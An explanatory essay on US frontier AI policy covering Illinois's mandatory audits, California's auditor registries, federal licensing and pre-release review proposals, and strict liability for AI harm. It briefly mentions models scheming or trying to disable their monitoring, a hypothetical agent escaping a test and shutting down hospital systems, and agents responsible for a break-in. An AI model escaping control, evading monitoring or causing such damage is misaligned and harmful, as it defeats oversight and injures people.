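Illinois became the first American state to require regular outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law uses "the same core regulatory template" as California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but from 2028 it also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification, though auditors will mainly verify that a developer followed its safety framework, rather than judge whether the safeguards in it are good enough.

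### The audit in Illinois

Most of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's text, including the ten subjects a framework must describe. Like New York, Illinois sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a maximum penalty of $3 million for violations after the first. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

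The developer chooses its own auditor, and no state body approves auditors in advance. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment must not depend on the result.

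Auditors may see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make them read those materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes. It is unclear whether "materials" includes the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to run new tests might not be able to insist on access to it.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the act that covers frameworks, release reports and summaries of internal-use risks. It must describe any material deviation, give the reasons for it and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The statute's audit requirement is narrower than the examination of "model risks and mitigations" that Mondaq (2026) describes.

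Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the act still lets the developer redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

An unfavorable audit report has no automatic consequences. The developer can reject the recommendations and continue to release models. But the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to comply with a framework, and a signed report that lists material deviations would be strong evidence of such a failure. The same maximum applies to a developer that does not get an audit.

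New York's rewritten RAISE Act leaves outside evaluation optional, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds "no analog in California or New York law" for the Illinois audit. Some news reports contradict this, including Capitol News Illinois (2026), which reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it.

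### Keeping a promise and making a good one

Suppose one developer promises in its framework to have outside experts do a month of biological testing before every release, but skips the testing for one model out of six. A second developer promises only to "consider" biological risk, and a manager spends an afternoon doing so. An auditor in Illinois would report a material deviation at the first company and none at the second, even though the first company's models are probably safer.

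To judge whether a company's safety measures were adequate, an auditor would need a standard for how much risk is acceptable, which neither the Illinois act nor SB 53 contains. A compliance audit instead checks whether the company followed its own framework, so it adds most when that framework is specific. It also gives companies a new reason to write vague frameworks, because deviations from a vague promise are harder to find.

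Compliance audits could settle some disputes. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have examined OpenAI's internal evidence about the model's autonomy and published a conclusion. An audit would have added little when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Even if the pledge had been in Anthropic's legally required framework, the auditor would have checked only whether the company published the change and a justification on time.

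Auditors may have to examine whether a developer's safety claims are true, because the part of the act that they must audit also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer claims that its safeguards reliably block requests for help with pathogens, an auditor can hardly check compliance with the ban without examining whether they do. However, the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a cautious auditor might check only whether the claim qualifies for that exemption.

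Audits also raise the chance of detecting a violation, but they do not raise the penalty. Suppose a developer would save $20 million by skipping a promised test and that, without an audit, the Attorney General would have a 5 per cent chance of finding out. With a $1 million penalty, the expected cost of skipping the test would be $50,000. If an audit raised the chance to 90 per cent, the expected cost would be $900,000, still far less than the saving. The audit would not change the decision of a company that weighs only the penalty. Publishing the auditor's findings may matter more.

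### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The EU's Code of Practice requires independent outside evaluators to test the model itself for systemic risks. They can find dangers that the company missed, and because their findings go into the model report, they may find them in time to affect the release. An Illinois audit might take place months after the model's release.

Under the code, a company does not need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it cannot find adequate evaluators. The first exception avoids wasting scarce experts on minor variants. The second is more worrying, because it weakens the rule where expertise is scarcest and gives a reluctant company little reason to search hard. Illinois does not have this second exception, so a developer that fails to find an auditor breaks the law.

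The EU code relies on the company's own yearly review to check compliance with the framework, while Illinois requires an outside check. The EU requires a different outside check, which Illinois leaves to the developer, so a company that operates in both places will face both requirements.

### California regulates the auditors

California takes a third approach by regulating AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text of SB 813 expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing or releasing a model (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

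SB 813 creates an official status for auditors called "independent verification organization". By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for this status and set up an application process. Applicants must show their qualifications and explain the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise and are free of the assessed company's control. A verifier may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the findings.

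The agency must also develop procedures for suspending a verifier or ending its designation. Possible grounds include conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in an audit report, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity. Each verifier must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding.

AB 1405 covers AI auditors more broadly and requires the agency to set up a public registry of them by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. The law has separate rules for licensed accountants, whose own board investigates complaints against them.

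Both bills became weaker as they moved through the legislature. A mid-2026 version of SB 813 covered assessments under an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of compliance with state law, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The enacted definition of a covered audit mentions only the internal controls, processes and systems needed to comply with state law. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. According to CalMatters, the final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

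### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Connecticut's legislature went further towards judging adequacy, but on a small scale. In May 2026 it passed HB 5222, which FastDemocracy (2026) lists as Public Act 26-100. The bill directs the Department of Consumer Protection to run a pilot programme with up to five verification organisations. The pilot section takes effect in October 2027, and the programme ends in March 2031. According to an analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), each applicant must name the risks it will assess, propose a definition of "acceptable levels of risk" and choose measurable targets. Applicants must also describe how they will monitor models after verification and correct problems.

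Participation is voluntary for AI companies. The incentive is legal, since Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this model, says a verified company gains "evidentiary support" if someone sues it. California's SB 813 is more limited and makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. Fathom was also the source of that bill, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

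Fathom describes a system in which the state sets safety goals and private experts check whether companies meet them. But according to the legislature's analysis, these verifiers also propose the level of acceptable risk. If one verifier accepted a 1 per cent failure rate for a safeguard and another accepted 5 per cent, a developer could choose the second. The department would have to prevent this when it decides which verifiers to approve.

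Virginia's original bill would have let verification organisations apply for a state licence, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *SB384* (2026). The enacted version, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), only tells a legislative commission to study whether such a licensing system is feasible and to report by 1 November 2026.

| Regime | Must developers take part? | What the outsider checks | Source of the standard |
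|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, large frontier developers every year from 2028 | Compliance with the act and the developer's framework | Mostly the developer's framework |
| EU code | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | The model's systemic risks | The company's risk criteria, which the AI Office can challenge |
| California SB 813 | No | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | State law |
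| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | Whether safeguards keep risks acceptable | The verifier's own proposal, subject to state approval |
| Virginia | No programme yet | Under study | Under study |

### Why the audit survived in Illinois

California and New York both cut outside checks from their bills in 2025. A year later, Illinois enacted an audit requirement much like the one in California's July 2025 draft, but starting in 2028 instead of 2030.

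Required outside audits already had support in Illinois, where an earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, would have required an outside auditor to report each year on whether a developer had followed its safety protocol. The technology industry continued to object. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that SB 315's audit requirement met resistance in debate and names TechNet, a coalition of technology executives. The bill still passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk.

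The most plausible explanation for Illinois's audit requirement is that California and New York already required large developers to write and follow a safety framework. The audit was therefore the main new burden in the Illinois bill, and legislators could add it without reopening the argument over whether to regulate frontier AI at all. Public alarm over the Hugging Face break-in cannot explain the requirement, because the news came out ten days after Pritzker signed the law.

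OpenAI's support probably helped as well. Mondaq reports that the company called SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country" and said that the three states were "beginning to create a de facto national framework". The second remark suggests that OpenAI valued consistency between states, which would let it run one compliance programme for all of them. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed the bill.

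OpenAI also had less to fear from this audit than from an outside judgment of its safety. The auditor would compare the company's conduct with its own framework, which OpenAI writes and can amend, and which contains relatively few specific commitments. An audit would cost little for a company of OpenAI's size, and its largest rivals would have to pay for one too. OpenAI therefore risked little with its endorsement, though it may also have believed that audits would make AI safer.

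### Finding auditors and keeping them independent

Opponents doubt that enough competent auditors exist. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a registry without such standards would produce audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust". Rob Ellerveld, who runs the Transparency Coalition, replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI.

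The comparison with accounting supports both of them. Audited accounts are valuable partly because accountants have detailed rules for what a company must count and how. Nobody has comparable rules for judging whether a model's safeguards against biological misuse are adequate. An auditor needs much less guidance to check whether a committee met, a test took place or a company published a document on time. Bennett's objection is therefore weaker against the compliance audit in Illinois than against audits that judge safety itself.

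Delay may not solve the shortage of auditors, because few firms will train them for a service that nobody has to buy. Illinois creates demand from January 2028. California's registry could help with quality, but it is not due until a year later. It may also be expensive to run. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

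A second problem arises when the developer pays the auditor. The Illinois act bars payment that depends on the audit's results, but an auditor who wants the contract again next year still has a reason to be lenient. A developer that dislikes a report can hire another auditor, and the act does not require it to explain the change. The act also does not penalise an auditor who writes a misleading report.

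Supporters can point to the disclosure rules, which require the report to name the people who worked on it and describe their conflicts of interest and methods, and require the lead auditor to sign it. In California, an auditor with a bad record could also lose its designation or its place on the registry, which would hurt its business elsewhere. These measures help if somebody reads the reports closely. A stronger remedy would be for the state to choose the auditor and pay the fee. Illinois could raise the money with few new administrative arrangements, since the act already makes large developers share the cost of administering it.

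Rules for auditors could also discourage independent researchers. If a university team finds a dangerous flaw in a model and publishes it, the company might complain that the team conducted an audit without registering under AB 1405. That legal risk could deter small teams. SB 813, however, defines an AI auditor as someone who audits on behalf of a third party, and a covered audit as one of the controls needed to comply with state law. If officials read AB 1405 the same way, it would not apply to researchers who test a public model on their own initiative. The Government Operations Agency could settle this in its regulations.

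### Added to the template, in a limited form

The common model did not prevent states from requiring outside audits. California and New York dropped compulsory audits before any state had enacted a duty to publish and follow a safety framework, and Illinois added them after two states had enacted one. The model may have made audits easier to design, because a compliance auditor needs written commitments to check a developer's conduct against.

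But the template also affects what auditors look for. In Illinois, auditors mainly check developers against their own frameworks, and SB 813 defines covered audits by reference to state law, which requires no particular level of safety. Under all the American laws, an outside judgment of whether safeguards are adequate is optional. If New York's new office set minimum standards for frameworks, as Gounardes has proposed, and Illinois did the same, the existing audit would become much more demanding even if the auditors' instructions stayed the same.

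Illinois legislators also tried to keep a weaker federal rule from replacing the audit requirement. Developers may comply with a federal law instead of the act only if the state designates that law as a substitute. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits that are at least as strict as the act's and that cover the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" and incident reporting. Congress could still override this condition by preempting the act.

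## Licensing and government approval before release

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI development above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that failed to meet its safety standards. That September the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a short framework for a law requiring companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. To qualify, a company would have to manage its risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents.

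These conditions resemble the contents of a safety framework, but the company would have to convince a public authority that it met them.

Licensing soon dropped out of the main bills. Neither the vetoed SB 1047 nor the laws later passed in California, New York and Illinois made developers wait for a permit, and New York deleted even its ban on unsafe releases. According to CSIS, the federal government had come to worry more about overregulation than about safety. No legislature had yet enacted a publish-and-follow duty, so such duties cannot have displaced licensing at this stage. Companies' voluntary frameworks might have made a licence seem less necessary, but the change in national politics is a better explanation.

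### What a licence changes

Suppose a developer has tested a model and cannot tell whether it would help a novice build a biological weapon. Under SB 53, the developer may release the model immediately if its own framework allows it. To impose a penalty, the state has to show that the developer broke its framework or another duty in the statute. Under a licensing law, the developer would first have to show that the model was safe enough, and the uncertain result would count against it.

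This burden of proof would decide many cases, because tests often give uncertain results, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's have. OpenAI has sometimes accepted the burden voluntarily, but no American law requires it to.

A licence also moves the decision about how much risk is acceptable from the company to the authority. This matters only if the authority has its own standard. If it accepted whatever criteria each applicant proposed, it would do little more than delay releases.

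If officials do nothing, a developer can release its model under SB 53, but not where the law requires a full licence. American drug law uses both defaults. A company may generally begin testing a new drug in people 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it.

A government can have the power to stop a model without requiring a licence to release it. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn, but the company does not need permission before selling it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a similar power for the federal government. *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی* (Mehr News Agency, relaying Reuters) describes a bill under which the Commerce Department would have to go to a judge to halt a model, which leaves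 the burden of proof with the government.

### Compulsory tests with no pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject with a bill on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The White House was warning at the time that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require anyone who develops a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights. Its testers would have to try to break the model's safeguards at least as hard as real attackers would.

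A developer that did not take part could not release its model commercially or as open source. The fine for breaking the law would be at least $1 million a day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

However, the bill gives the department no power to refuse a release. Testing ends with a formal report to the developer on the risks the department found, and the developer could release the model even if the report was damning. The bill contains no approval step, although Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, wrote that developers would have to submit information for "testing and approval". The department might still be able to delay a release, because the bill sets no deadline for the tests and a developer that released its model before they finished might no longer count as taking part.

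The bill puts off licensing. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan, based on the test results, recommending standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The senators who proposed a licence in 2023 now proposed collecting evidence first, which is also the main argument for SB 53. Under their bill, though, the government would produce the evidence itself rather than having to rely on companies' summaries.

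Some of the evidence would be hard to produce. The programme is supposed to estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control and scheming but also a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. A laboratory can test whether a model tries to disable its monitoring, but it can't test how the model will affect employment.

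Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill as a serious attempt at transparency and accountability. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

### Voluntary review under the June 2026 order

The White House began to support a weaker form of pre-release testing after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026. The model could find and exploit security flaws in software, and NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement alarmed officials who had resisted safety rules. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering an order to ensure that such models were "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Such an order would have put the burden of proof on developers, as a licence does.

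In May, President Trump abandoned a draft order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, according to Tom's Hardware. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reports that companies had wanted 14 days and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned him the measure would hurt the United States in its race with China. The two sides settled on 30 days for the final order.

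Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developers and the government choose these partners together. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Officials therefore cannot use the order to build a licensing system, though Congress could still create one.

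The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the review could miss a dangerous model: a major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. Because the review focuses on cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens might never qualify for it.

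Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that taking part in the voluntary framework could be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk its reputation and attract scrutiny from national security officials. The public can read OpenAI's safety framework but not the government's rules for testing OpenAI's models, so outsiders cannot tell how much the government asks for. The administration finished its detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had still not published it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

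### A review with a deadline

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, called the June order a step in the right direction but said in a press release, *STATEMENT* (2026), that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". He announced the American AI Security Act, the current proposal closest to a licensing requirement, on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

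According to MeriTalk, the proposal would have the Commerce Department write the rules and require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it for the first time or after a substantial modification. Developers would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model.

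If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. A company that submitted a model on 1 March would have an answer or the right to proceed by 30 April, even with one extension. The deadline would protect companies from an agency that never decides, but an overworked agency would let models through. If five developers submitted models in the same month and the NSA had enough specialists for three, the other two might reach the public without a proper review.

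How strict the bill is also depends on what the NSA may recommend. Gottheimer told CBS News in *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill* that the government should be able to say "This is OK" or "Make these changes". A recommendation to add a safeguard would be a condition of release, while a recommendation against releasing the model would amount to refusing a licence.

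| | SB 53 | June 2026 order | Risk Evaluation Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer submit its model? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides whether the risk is acceptable? | Developer | Developer | Developer, after a government report | Mainly the NSA, through its recommendations |
| Longest wait for a review | None | 30 days, if the developer takes part | No limit stated | 60 days |
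| What if the government does nothing? | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Release allowed if the developer is taking part | Release goes ahead after the deadline |

Unlike drug law for new medicines, none of the four makes approval an absolute condition of release. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists proposals that would go further, including one from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development until there is a federal agency to protect the public. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, but Trump can still veto their bills.

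### Stopping a release before harm

Unlike a disclosure rule, a licence requirement can keep a dangerous model off the market before anyone is hurt. SB 53 lets a developer release a model it knows to be dangerous if the developer's own framework allows this, and any penalties or lawsuits would come later. If the developer had published the model's weights, even an order to withdraw them would achieve little, because people would already have copies.

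A licensing requirement would also ease the competitive pressure behind Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. If every company needs approval, a careful company loses much less by waiting.

One objection to licensing is that foreign developers might continue releasing models without approval, which was Sacks's worry about China. A law could require approval for any model sold in the United States, wherever the developer is based, and the Risk Evaluation Act's ban covers foreign as well as interstate commerce. But an American licensing law could not stop a laboratory abroad from publishing its model's weights on a foreign website.

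Prevention also depends on the reviewer's ability to recognise a dangerous model. Suppose one model in 50 is dangerous, and the reviewer's tests catch 80 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly flag 10 per cent of safe ones. For every 50 models, the reviewer would on average stop 0.8 dangerous ones and 4.9 safe ones, or about six safe models for each dangerous one. If stopping a safe model costs $500 million, wrongly stopping 4.9 of them would cost about $2.5 billion.

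Whether that cost is worth paying depends on the harm prevented. If a dangerous model would cause $1 billion in damage, California's threshold for a catastrophe, the authority prevents $0.8 billion of harm on average and costs more than it saves. If the damage would be $10 billion, it prevents $8 billion and is clearly worthwhile. If better tests cut the false-alarm rate to 2 per cent, false alarms would cost about $0.5 billion, and licensing would save more than it costs even in the $1 billion case. These figures are invented, but much of the disagreement about licensing is over what the real ones would be.

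### Objections to a licensing authority

Critics have long suspected that established companies favour licensing because it keeps out competitors. OpenAI was the best-known AI company when Altman asked for licensing. A large developer can pay for a compliance department and wait two months more easily than a start-up that needs revenue from its first model. The Risk Evaluation Act would put start-ups at a greater disadvantage than SB 53 does, because it has no revenue threshold and its minimum fine is the same for all developers.

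A high compute threshold is better than an exemption for small companies, because a start-up's model may be as dangerous as Google's. Only companies already spending heavily on training would then need a licence. Leading developers also no longer seem to want licensing. Altman said the June 2026 order "gets the balance right", and the industry had lobbied to shorten even its voluntary review. If licensing mainly protected incumbents, one might expect them to ask for more of it, though they may dislike delay more than they fear start-ups.

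The government's lack of expertise is a more serious problem. Congress has not formally authorised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The June order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations would do the technical work. An authority that depended on developers to explain their own models would probably defer to them.

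The government has some relevant expertise. The NSA's specialists know hacking well and can use classified information that private evaluators never see. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. According to CSIS, the Center also has agreements to test models from five leading developers before release. An approval system limited to cyber risks therefore seems feasible sooner than one that covers everything in a company's safety framework. The NSA would find biological risk harder to judge, and the Energy Department, with its national laboratories, might be better suited to that work.

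A review also takes time. If a developer made four substantial updates a year and each review took the full 60 days, it would have an update under review for 240 days of the year. Some of those updates would fix safety problems, so review could delay the fixes.

But the wait can also help defenders. Anthropic held Mythos back from the public so that selected partners could strengthen their defences before attackers had anything similar, and the June order provides for the same kind of early access. Thirty days is also close to the 20 business days that the EU code suggests testers need for most risks. Reviewers could start before the company finishes its own tests, and legislators could let companies release urgent fixes immediately.

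Officials might also use the power to punish companies they dislike. An administration could approve its friends' models within a week and delay its critics' models with repeated questions. The concern is easy to understand in Anthropic's case, since Geo News reports that the company had clashed repeatedly with the Trump administration. Even under the voluntary order, officials help decide which partners get a powerful model early, and they could grant that access unfairly.

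Yet the government can already stop a model without a licensing law. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026, ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration issued an export-control directive barring people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A licensing law could give companies more protection than this kind of action does if it included published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal, but it would give them less if it kept the criteria classified and left the decision to one official.

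The hardest objection to answer is that some models can do harm before their developers apply to release them. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during internal testing. The Risk Evaluation Act defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, and the American AI Security Act requires a review before release. Neither would have required approval for those tests.

One reply is to license training or internal use as well. The Risk Evaluation Act covers a company once it takes steps to begin a training run, so the Energy Department could ask about a model before release, though it could not stop the work. But an authority that licensed training would have to decide before anyone knew what the finished model could do. It could judge the developer's security and monitoring at that stage, which is closer to licensing a laboratory than approving a product. The Congressional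 Research Service also warns that if companies hand over their models, a government system holding sensitive details of several companies' models would attract spies.

### Whether framework laws prepare the way

A licensing authority would need people who can test a model, a standard to test it against and the legal power to refuse a licence. Publish-and-follow laws can help regulators write the standard, because they can compare companies' published thresholds and safeguards, see which ones recur and turn the best into licence conditions. An authority that started in 2023 would have had almost no published frameworks to learn from.

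These laws have done much less to provide the testers. Neither California's emergency office nor New York's new office has specific power to test models. The federal government's ability to test models has grown through voluntary agreements and worries about Mythos, not through enforcing any framework law. The EU's AI Office does have the power to evaluate models, but that power comes from the AI Act rather than from the duty to write a framework.

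Congress could combine the two. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published the draft Great American AI Act two days after the June order. The bill would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reports. It would also require large developers to report critical safety incidents. The Center's standards would be voluntary, but a licensing authority could later use the experience its staff would gain in evaluating models.

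Framework laws do not appear to have ended the pressure for stronger rules. Gottheimer introduced his bill more than a year after SB 53, and he did not present the state laws as a reason to wait. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the business group Leadership Now Project called that month for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The sponsors of the state laws were not satisfied either. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (2026), Gounardes, Bores, Wiener and two Illinois legislators called the question of how to protect the public "even more urgent".

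The laws may still have influenced what their sponsors propose next. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November, and the agenda that Crowell & Moring attributes to him includes transparency, independently verified safety standards and fines, but not a licence. Gounardes wants New York to set minimum standards for frameworks. Both proposals build on the duty to publish and follow a framework, and neither would require developers to get government approval before releasing a model. This is weak evidence that the laws displaced calls for licensing, because Wiener's 2024 bill did not include a licence either.

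## Strict liability for harm

A person injured by an AI model may be able to sue its developer under ordinary law, and SB 53 leaves that right in place. The court would apply one of three rules, which differ in what the victim must prove.

Under negligence, the victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises. *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a congressional discussion of rogue AI agents, lists these elements. Product liability instead applies if the product had a defect or came without adequate warnings. Under strict liability, the victim must prove only that the activity caused the harm. American law reserves this rule mainly for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people take care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite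 and keeping a tiger as examples.

An AI agent might escape from a test, shut down a hospital's computers and cause $40 million in injuries to patients, even though its developer took every precaution a reasonable expert would have taken. The developer would owe nothing under negligence but the full $40 million under strict liability. Under product liability, it would pay if the patients could prove a defect, which for a design flaw often means identifying a feasible, safer design.

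Courts have started to apply product liability to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. The company argued that it provided a service, not a product. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the court let the case continue because her claims arose from alleged design defects, such as the lack of an age check, not from the ideas the chatbot expressed. The ruling did not decide whether the chatbot was defective.

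### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that strict liability should apply to developing frontier AI, as it does to using dynamite or keeping tigers. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer law review article, identifies two weaknesses in current American law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages, which are paid on top of the victim's compensation, only in limited circumstances.

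Proving negligence is hard when nobody knows which precautions work. A developer could follow industry best practice and still create a serious risk. Courts in negligence cases also tend to examine how a company carried out an activity, and seldom ask whether it should have undertaken the activity at all. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to ask that question itself, because it must pay for the harm however careful it was.

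But strict liability works only up to the amount a company can pay. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but a developer with only $20 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is $20 million. A safeguard that costs $30 million and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but reduce the developer's expected liability by only $10 million. A developer that looked only at its own costs would not buy it.

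Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes charging the developer for the uninsurable risk earlier, when it causes an accident small enough to compensate. In this example, expected harm exceeds expected liability by $80 million. Suppose the same model also has a 1-in-50 chance of causing an accident with $50 million in damage. If a court added $4 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, the expected cost of that award would be $4 billion divided by 50, or $80 million, which closes the gap. The $30 million safeguard would then pay for itself, provided it also halved the risk of the smaller accident.

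The method fails if the smaller accident is as unlikely as the catastrophe. In this example, the punitive award would then have to be $80 billion, which the company could not pay. Weil's proposal therefore depends on "warning shots", accidents that resemble the disaster but are much more likely.

Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had not happened. If jurors put it at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the award in the example would fall from $4 billion to $400 million. A $4 billion award would be 80 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would satisfy the Constitution. Probably the largest legal obstacle to Weil's proposal is that courts would have to accept that a punitive award may reflect risks to people other than the claimant.

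### Who caused the harm, and who can pay

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim still has to prove causation. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that several parties may share responsibility for one agent: the model's maker, the cloud provider, the business that customised the agent and the user who gave it a task. Causation is even harder to prove with open models. If a terrorist builds a weapon with a model that three other companies have modified, a court would have to decide whether the original developer is liable.

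Weil's strict liability rule would make causation easier to prove. The victim would only have to connect the injury to the developer's activity, whereas a negligence case requires connecting it to a particular lapse, such as a test the developer skipped. That would be enough to decide a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. After a terrorist attack, a court would still have to decide how to divide the damages.

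Besides punitive damages, Weil wants to address the insolvency problem by requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, as Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes. If the developer in the example had to buy $50 billion of cover on top of its own $20 billion, its expected cost would rise to about $70 million. Halving the risk would then save it $35 million, enough to justify the $30 million safeguard. This assumes that the insurer can measure the risk and lowers the premium when the developer adds the safeguard, but insurers have no history of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums.

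Panellists at the discussion Keith covered considered the Price-Anderson Act, a precedent from nuclear power. The Act makes nuclear operators buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a large accident, but it also caps their liability. Under a similar cap, AI developers would not have to pay for all the damage from the worst disasters, which is the problem Weil set out to solve.

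Another objection is that compensation comes only after people have died, and a large enough disaster might leave no court to award it. Weil replies that liability changes behaviour in advance, because companies that expect to pay damages will take care. Punitive damages for smaller accidents are meant to extend this incentive to disasters that would leave nobody alive to sue.

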